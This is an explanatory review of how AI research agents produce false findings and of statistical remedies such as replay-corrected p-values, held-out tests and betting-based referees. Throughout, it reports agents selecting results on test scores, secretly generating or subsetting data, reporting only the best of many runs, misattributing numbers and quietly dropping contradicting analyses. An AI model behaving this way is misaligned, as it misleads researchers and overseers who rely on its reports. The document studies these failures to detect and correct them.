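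In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two research systems on a task they had invented, so neither system could have seen it in training. The systems had to write programs that learned a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes. The study is partly an experiment, because the researchers controlled the data but tested complete research systems. The language models underlying the systems are now more than a year old.

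Luo and colleagues studied selective reporting by looking at how each system chooses which of its experiments to pursue or report. Machine-learning researchers normally fit a model on training data, choose between models on validation data, and use the test data once, for the final score. Both systems could see test scores while they were still choosing.

The researchers took five experiments from each of 20 projects and ranked them from best to worst. They then reversed the test scores, so the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. Each system made 200 choices with the original scores and 200 with the reversed ones.

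| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original → reversed | AI Scientist v2, original → reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% → 43.5% | 82.0% → 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% → 10.0% | 0.0% → 49.0% |

Test scores clearly influenced both systems, and AI Scientist v2 more strongly. But the reversed scores created an unusual conflict between excellent validation results and a terrible test result, which might also make a reader suspect that something was wrong with the experiment. The study therefore shows that selection on test scores can occur, but not how much it inflates the results in a typical paper.

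The inflation shrinks as the test set grows. Suppose five models each have a true accuracy of 70% and their errors are independent. Reporting the best of the five would overstate accuracy by about half a percentage point on the 10,000 test examples used here, and by nearly four points on a set of 200.

Neither Agent Laboratory nor AI Scientist v2 consistently picked whatever looked best. When Luo and colleagues offered two equally valid measures of accuracy and made one look worse, Agent Laboratory's choice depended mainly on which measure the prompt listed first. AI Scientist v2, however, chose easy datasets more often when it was shown earlier systems' scores on them (47.1% of its choices, compared with 18.0% without the scores).

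The evidence of invented data comes from a different test, in which the researchers mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test examples. Even a program that had learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80% or 70%, respectively. They ran each system 20 times.

AI Scientist v2 exceeded the limit in five runs, scoring 100% in three, 97.5% in one and 80.3% in one. In these runs it used only part of the supplied data or generated its own, and it sometimes did not disclose this in the final paper. Agent Laboratory generated its own data in one run and used a subset in another, and disclosed neither. It logged faster training or prototyping as the reason for generating data.

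The programs behind these scores did run, but on different data from those the paper described. Luo and colleagues found no system that had trained on the test data. They suggest that the systems' internal scoring rewards quick routes to high performance. This explanation is narrower than saying that the systems fabricated results because an experiment had failed.

### Submitting the best of many runs

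Agents have also selected favourable runs in more recent tests. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a case study, InnovationEval, in which agents trained nearly identical models many times and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they were aware of it. Without the selection that the task did not allow, little of the claimed improvement remained.

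Runs of the same training program give different scores because they start from different random numbers. If the scores of 20 such runs have a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best will be about 1.9 points above their average. Choosing the best run separately for each dataset repeats this gain, so a method with no advantage can appear better on all of them.

An audit by Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggests that agents misreport real numbers more often than they invent them. They examined submissions to a benchmark in which nine agents each worked on 15 open research problems. An AI judge had passed only 21 of the 135 submissions on integrity. They labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 submissions by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run.

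Checking whether a reported number appears somewhere in the files would miss most misattributed numbers. In this sample, such a check accepted 87% to 95% of them. Pass rates also depend on how strict the judge is. When the researchers regraded 30 submissions with a different model and software, twice as many passed.

A finding with a misattributed number may still be true, since the correct number might support the same conclusion. A false finding can also rest on a correctly attributed number, such as the best result from 20 runs. An auditor who traced that result to its source would find nothing wrong unless the other 19 runs were also on record.

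### Why audits cannot give a false-positive rate

Auditors start from a system's reported findings and don't know how many questions with no real effect it investigated, so at best they can estimate what share of the findings is false. As with Liu's forecasting agents, that share depends partly on how many of the investigated questions involve a real effect.

An audit that finds half of a system's reported findings to be false is compatible with very different false-positive rates. Suppose the system detects 80% of real effects. If half of the questions it investigated had a real effect, its false-positive rate is 80%. If only one in ten did, the rate is about 9%.

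The Kosmos audit is also too small to estimate the share of false findings. Even if the two unsupported claims were false and the four claims were a random sample of Kosmos's output, the 95% interval for that share would run from 7% to 93%.

Analyses that a system tried and abandoned are usually missing from its final paper, but some remain in its logs. Cunningham gave minimum-wage data to 300 Claude agents, some of them prompted to expect a particular effect. Personal Learnings recounts that, in the session logs Claude Code saves, he found agents quietly dropping analyses that contradicted the expected direction.

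Luo and colleagues measured how much access to logs and code helps an AI auditor. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 200 projects, half of which had selected their results on test scores. From the paper alone, it flagged 32% of the projects with this problem and 25% of those without it. With the logs and code as well, it flagged 67% and 27%. That is a large improvement, but even with these records, if only one paper in ten had the problem, about 78% of the papers it flagged would be false alarms.

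## Methods that reduce false findings and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Liu's instruction to apply a 5% standard removed most of the forecasting agents' false positives, but the agents missed many more real predictors and still judged their own evidence. Other methods rely less on the agent's judgment. Some correct its p-value for the way it selects results, and others base the final decision on a test that it cannot influence.

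### Replaying the agent to correct its p-value

Gunsilius and colleagues correct a reported p-value by estimating the selection multiplier, the measure of how strongly the agent favours an analysis with a low p-value. The researcher lets the agent finish its work as usual and then takes five steps:

1. Draw many random subsamples of the data, each perhaps a tenth of the original size.
2. Run the agent's final code, unchanged, on every subsample.
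3. Put a subsample in the favourable group if the code gives a p-value at or below the one the agent reported, and in the unfavourable group otherwise.
4. Start a fresh copy of the agent on subsamples from each group, with the original prompt, and count how often it chooses the same analysis again.
5. Combine the two rates into a corrected p-value.

If u is the reported p-value, a₁ the rate in the favourable group and a₀ the rate in the unfavourable group, then

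corrected p = u × a₁ / [u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀]

Suppose an agent analyses data on 2,000 people and reports p = 0.02. The researcher reruns the agent on 200 favourable and 200 unfavourable subsamples of 200 people each. The agent chooses the same analysis on 60 of the favourable subsamples (30%) and 20 of the unfavourable ones (10%). If there were no real effect, the p-value would be at or below 0.02 on 2% of datasets. The agent would choose the analysis on 10.4% of all datasets (0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 10%), and on 0.6% it would both choose the analysis and get a p-value that small. The corrected p-value is 0.6/10.4, or about 0.058, so the finding is no longer significant.

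Two runs can carry out the same analysis with different code, so after each run the agent states its statistical model and null hypothesis in response to a fixed prompt. In response to a second prompt, it compares its description with the original agent's and judges whether the two match, ignoring differences in notation or variable names.

The subsamples contain no repeated rows. The more common bootstrap draws rows with replacement, so one person can appear several times. An agent might notice the duplicates and change its behaviour, in which case the replays would not show how it treats ordinary data.

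Gunsilius and colleagues checked the method on cases where they knew the selection rule. They gave GPT-6-Luna a list of 108 regressions on the immigration data and told it exactly how to choose one. Three different rules all led to the same regression on the full data, with p = 0.026. They then calculated the exact correction by applying each rule to 20,000 subsamples.

| Rule for choosing what to report | Corrected p-value from replays | Exact corrected p-value |
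|---|---|---|
| Always report one regression named in advance | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Report the regression with the most negative t-statistic | 0.035 | 0.038 |
| Report the named regression if it is negative and significant, otherwise the most negative alternative | 0.366 | 0.350 |

The same p-value from the same data can be fairly strong evidence or almost none, depending on what the agent would have reported if the data had been different.

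### How many false and real findings survive

The table shows how often GPT-6-Luna's lead finding was significant before and after correction. After correction, a finding counts as significant only if the upper 95% confidence bound on its corrected p-value is below 0.05, to allow for the limited number of replays.

| Data | Replays per dataset | Agent's own p-value | After replay correction | Test fixed in advance |
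|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trial, no effect | 240 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 5% by design |
| Simulated trial, no effect | 640 | 98.0% | 5.1% | 5% by design |
| Real data, placebo treatment | 240 | 97.1% | 5.9% | 5% by design |
| Simulated trial, employment up 6.2 points | 240 | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
| Simulated trial, employment up 9.6 points | 240 | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

The correction removed nearly all the false positives. The remaining rates were 5.1% (5 of 99 datasets) and 5.9% (6 of 102), but with samples this small, the true rates could be from about 2% to 12%.

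The correction also removed many real findings. With the smaller effect, the agent's main finding on 12 of the 99 datasets was about an outcome that the programme did not affect. The correction kept 49 of the other 87 findings (56.3%). Since it kept 49 in all, it must have rejected all 12 false ones. By the same arithmetic, it rejected the single false finding in the trials with the larger effect.

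The correction accounts for only part of the gap between 78.8% and 49.5%. When the researchers ran the agent's chosen programs on fresh data with the smaller effect, the programs detected it 67.9% of the time on average, so about 11 of the 29 points come from the agent's choice of analysis. The small number of replays may also have reduced detections. With 240 replays, the corrected test had a false-positive rate of only 2.0%, which suggests it was stricter than necessary.

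The corrected p-value is often very imprecise. On the simulated null data, 19 of the 99 original analyses never recurred, even with 640 replays. In those cases the method cannot estimate a corrected p-value and treats the finding as not significant. Where the analysis did recur in the favourable group, the 95% interval for the corrected p-value was 0.71 wide on average. So users often learn only that the replays could not confirm the finding.

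Most of the expense comes from rerunning the agent. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the computer took to run it. Using a small pilot to decide how best to divide the replays between the two groups cut the number needed by a factor of three to five, but the minimum-wage analysis still used 3,000. Each run cost $1.68 in the earlier study of agents with assigned political views. At that price, 640 replays would cost about $1,075 and 3,000 about $5,000.

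### When the replay correction can fail

The method assumes that the agent favours significant results at least as strongly on subsamples as on the full data. This can fail because real effects tend to have smaller t-statistics in smaller samples. Suppose a competing outcome has a real effect with a t-statistic of 3 in the full data. In a subsample a tenth of the size, its t-statistic would typically be about 0.95. On the full data, the agent would often report the competing outcome and choose the original analysis only when its p-value was even smaller. On the subsamples, the competing outcome would displace the original analysis much less often, so the replays would make the agent look less selective than it was. More replays would only measure the wrong quantity more precisely. An agent that is more selective on subsamples is less of a problem, since it only makes the test too strict.

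The method depends on correct code, truthful reporting and the agent's ability to recognise matching analyses. For weaker models, Gunsilius and colleagues recommend that a stronger model check the matches, as GPT-6.1-Sol did in the minimum-wage application.

The method requires the units in the data to be independent. Researchers can use related observations if they keep them together. In the immigration application, for example, each subsample contained 16 of the 46 countries with all their respondents. The method does not cover time series or spatial data, so it cannot be applied to Liu's monthly stock returns.

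### Testing on data the agent has not seen

A researcher can avoid modelling the agent's choices by withholding some data and testing the agent's chosen analysis on it. Liu tried this with the forecasting agents. Each agent submitted a model, and a preset Clark–West test compared the model's forecasts with the historical mean over 360 later months that the agent could not see. On null data, at most 5% of the results were positive. When the data contained a real predictor with an R² of 1%, the test detected it in only 25% to 28% of cases for the commercial agents. Claude Opus 5.5 had detected it in 45% of cases when it judged its own evidence under the 5% instruction.

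The test period was about half as long as the 700 months the agents had analysed, but that does not fully explain the low rate. A planned one-sided test of the right predictor over 360 months would detect its effect about 60% of the time. The agents also had to find that predictor and estimate its effect from the earlier data, and errors at either stage would make their forecasts worse.

Withholding half of the data from the simulated job-support trial would lose about as many detections as the replay correction did. A test that detects the smaller effect 78.8% of the time with 2,000 people would detect it about 50% of the time with 1,000. For the larger effect, the rate would fall from 99.0% to about 86%. The replay correction detected the two effects 49.5% and 87.9% of the time. The estimates for the split are optimistic because they assume that the agent always picks employment after seeing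 only half the data. But a split requires one run of the agent instead of 241, and it doesn't require any assumption about how the agent selects its analysis. Gunsilius and colleagues object that a split restricts the agent's flexibility, which is part of the reason for using an agent.

The batch timing rule of He and colleagues wastes less data because every batch counts as evidence, but it requires a randomised treatment and a fixed outcome.

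Withheld data must also be independent of the data the agent explored. Liu's series recycled historical values, so the same sequences appeared in the explored and withheld periods, and a model could exploit them in both. Withheld data lose their value if the agent learns the result and tries again, because it is then searching those data too.

### A referee that can check every day

In *Propose, Don't Judge*, Qu, Chen and Wang (2026) guard against false findings from repeated attempts by scoring each proposal only on data that arrive after the agent submits it. Their agents propose investment factors, which are rules for ranking stocks, for example by recent price changes. A fixed program, called the referee, determines whether each factor is admitted to a portfolio. Its evidence each day is the rank correlation between the factor's ranking of the stocks from the day before and that day's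 returns.

An ordinary 5% test allows for only one look at the data, and with enough daily looks a false positive becomes almost certain. The referee avoids this by treating the evidence as a series of bets. Each factor starts with a capital of 1, which changes every day:

new capital = old capital × (1 + λX)

X is the day's rank correlation and λ is the share of the capital at stake, which the referee sets before X is known. With λ = 0.8, a correlation of +0.10 raises the capital by 8% and one of −0.10 lowers it by 8%. If a factor has no predictive power, X is zero on average, so the expected capital never rises above 1, whatever λ the referee sets.

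Suppose the referee admits a factor once its capital reaches 20, and let q be the chance that a useless factor ever gets there. Someone who stopped betting at that moment would hold at least 20 with probability q, so the average final capital would be at least 20q. Since the average cannot exceed 1, q is at most 5%. This limit covers the chance of ever reaching 20, so checking daily cannot push the error rate above 5%. This result is called Ville's inequality.

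A factor needs more capital to be admitted when there are many candidates. Qu and colleagues allow for 2,000 submissions, so the first factor needs a capital of 40,000 (2,000/0.05). If two factors qualify together, each needs 20,000, and if ten do, each needs 4,000. This rule keeps the expected share of useless factors among those admitted at or below 5%. An agent cannot get around the rule by resubmitting near-copies of a rejected factor, because each copy uses up one of the 2,000 places.

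In a simulated market, the referee admitted no false factors. Qu and colleagues compared it with three shortcuts: checking a t-test daily, lowering the threshold as a candidate ages, and admitting every candidate after 126 days. These admitted between 0.26 and 0.85 false factors per submission, whether a fixed script, a simple learning algorithm or a language model proposed the candidates. In a further test, resubmitting rejected candidates under new names led the daily t-test and the falling threshold to admit more false factors, but the referee still admitted none.

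The researchers also replayed up to ten years of Chinese stock prices. When the fixed script proposed factors, the referee admitted an average of 11.7 per run whose later predictive power was below a preset minimum, compared with 86 to 196 under the shortcuts. A factor can have a real effect that is too small to reach the minimum, so many of these were not false positives in the usual sense. The guarantee may not apply to a language model in this experiment, because the model could have learned about those years in training.

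The referee typically took about 500 trading days, or two years, to admit a factor with enough predictive power, compared with 122 to 214 days under the shortcuts. It would need more than five years to admit a factor with exactly the minimum predictive power. Partly because of this delay, the referee's portfolio performed worse than one that admitted every factor. Its Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, was 0.33 to 0.50 after costs, compared with 0.59 to 0.77.

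A simpler rule without betting provides much of the same protection. Qu and colleagues applied one to the same candidates, testing each candidate once after 500 days and correcting for the number of candidates. With four families of factors, the simpler rule admitted 16.4 weak factors per run, not far above the referee's 11.7, and produced a better portfolio. With nine families, including many with small real effects, the simpler rule admitted 41.4 and the referee 9.8, because the referee's threshold was much higher. The main advantages of betting are that a user can check at any time and that strong factors can pass early.

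A sequential test also has to account for dependence between days. If good days tend to follow good days, the referee can profit by betting more after a good day, even on a factor whose average correlation is zero. In simulations with strong dependence, an unadjusted test admitted 15.4% of such factors over ten years, although its nominal limit was 5%. Adjusting each day's value for the previous day's reduced this to 2.4%.

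### POPPER: combining different tests

POPPER, the system that Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the same idea to combine different tests of one hypothesis. An agent designs a series of tests, and the system converts each p-value into an e-value, a number that works like the daily change in the referee's capital. One standard conversion is

e = 1 / (2√p)

A p-value can be converted to an e-value with the formula 1/(2√p), which averages 1 when the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.01 becomes 5, a p-value of 0.25 becomes 1, and a p-value of 0.64 becomes about 0.6. E-values from independent tests can be multiplied, so two tests that each give p = 0.01 have a product of 25, which exceeds the threshold of 20 for a 5% error rate. The agent can keep adding tests and stop whenever the product reaches that threshold.

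*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) cites POPPER as evidence that agents can test claims critically, noting that it performed about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians in a fraction of the time. But the paper points out that POPPER only analyses existing databases, and that its developers documented a false positive in which an agent mistook a significant genetic association in one type of white blood cell for evidence of gene regulation.

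The guarantee requires each p-value to be valid given the results of earlier tests. If an agent runs the same regression twice on the same data and gets p = 0.01 both times, each run contributes a factor of 5 and the product is 25, although the second run adds no evidence. The product is also too large if the agent tries several regressions within one test and reports only the lowest p-value. POPPER leaves the design of the tests to the agent, so its error control depends on those tests being valid. POPPER confirmed 78% of null hypotheses when it ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

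### Training agents to test hypotheses

Training might reduce the false findings that come from a poor choice of statistical test. In *Fisher-R1*, Miao and colleagues trained an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters on 8,642 simulated tasks. Each task contains a question and a dataset, and the agent must choose a method, compute a p-value and decide whether to reject the null hypothesis. The tasks include null, borderline and medium-sized effects, and some contain missing values or extreme observations.

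The model first learned from 3,851 worked examples by Claude Sonnet 4.6 that had reached the right decision. It then practised by trial and error, with 90% of its reward depending on how close its p-value was to that of a reference analysis. To measure closeness, the researchers convert both p-values to z-scores and calculate

reward = exp(−|z_reported − z_reference|)

If the reference p-value is 0.05 (z = 1.96) and the agent reports 0.01 (z = 2.58), this part of the reward is 0.54 instead of 1, so the agent gains nothing by overstating a result's significance.

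Miao and colleagues tested the trained agent on P-Bench, which contains 425 tasks from published economics and biology papers and from biostatistics teaching materials. The agent's success rate on a single attempt was 21% higher in relative terms than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, and up to 26% higher on the hardest tasks. The agent also beat GPT-5.4, though that model is older than the GPT-6 agents that Gunsilius and colleagues tested.

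These gains do not show how much the false-positive rate fell, because P-Bench takes its answers from expert analyses of real data, not from data known to contain no effect. The simulated training tasks include true nulls, but a reference analysis also sets their answers. A valid test rejects about 5% of true nulls, and in those cases the agent is rewarded for reporting an effect that does not exist. Rewarding agreement with the reference analysis is a sensible way to teach sound testing, but it does not teach the agent to recognise a chance result. Each task also supplies the hypothesis, so the benchmark does not measure what happens when an agent searches for one.

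### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Preregistration normally works because the researcher commits to an analysis before collecting the data. Preregistration offers little protection when a language model produces the data, for example by labelling texts, because the researcher can try different prompts on an existing model before registering one. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering the whole procedure and a rule for which future models are eligible, then running the procedure on the first eligible model released afterwards.

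They tested the idea on two labelling tasks with no effect to find. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The researchers assume none were. In the other, models compared people's food diaries for two consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. With no intervention between the days, the later day should have been lower about half the time.

Thomas and colleagues tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. A combination counted as a successful hack if it led the model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or to judge the later day lower in at least 53% of the diaries. Combinations that succeeded on one model failed on the next one released in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. The researchers also preregistered an experiment in March 2026. Of the 7 combinations that had worked on the previous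 model, 6 failed on the first eligible new one, Grok 4.20. With so few cases, the 95% interval for that failure rate runs from 42% to nearly 100%. They report that the method still detects true effects about as well as repeating the measurement with the same model.

The protocol is a useful filter, but more than a quarter of the hacks still worked on the next model. Some of the hacks it blocked may have worked originally only by luck. The diary task used 100 pairs of days, and if each label were a coin toss, a combination would reach 53% about 31% of the time. It would then fall short of 53% on the next model 69% of the time, close to the 72.7% that the researchers observed.

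The proposal was designed for researchers who use a model to label data, and it would help less with data-analysis agents. A chance pattern that an agent finds in a dataset will still be there when the next model is released. The new model will get the same p-value from the same data if the registered plan fixes the exact analysis, and it may find a different false result if the plan leaves the analysis open.

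### Requiring an attempt at refutation

Fa and Culjak propose a standard for publishing non-experimental claims that agents helped produce. Every claim should come with evidence that someone tried to refute it. The agent that produced the analysis should also look for confounding, measurement error and arbitrary choices that could explain the result. Journals should require a runnable copy of the analysis so that reviewers can use their own agents to try to refute the main claim. Researchers used to skip such checks because they took too long, but Fa and Culjak argue that agents make refutation as quick as analysis.

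Their paper demonstrates the problem but does not test the standard. They gave two agents the same US health survey and asked one for evidence that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other for evidence of no correlation. Both succeeded. The table shows both results as the change in a depression score for each extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D in the blood.

| Agent's goal | Estimate | 95% interval | p-value |
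|---|---|---|---|
| Find fewer symptoms with more vitamin D | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 | 0.0006 |
| Find no correlation | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 | 0.855 |

The two agents' estimates are compatible, although Fa and Culjak describe their conclusions as conflicting. The agent that found no correlation reported an interval more than twice as wide as the other agent's, and it includes the other agent's estimate of −0.045. Its analysis was too imprecise to detect an association of that size, so its result is only weak evidence against the other agent's finding.

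A critic that searches for failed checks could dismiss real effects in the same way. If each of ten independent checks has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the effect will pass all ten only 11% of the time. A critic that reports any failure as a refutation will therefore usually reject it. Balani and Panda's request for brutal criticism had a similar result. To avoid this, a journal would have to fix in advance which checks count and how many a claim may fail.

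Fa and Culjak argue that an agent's findings in the empirical sciences should be treated as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them, because reanalyzing the same data cannot replace new evidence. This rule would stop many false findings from being published as conclusions. But it would also leave some questions open indefinitely, such as how a past change in the minimum wage affected employment, because nobody can rerun the event as an experiment.
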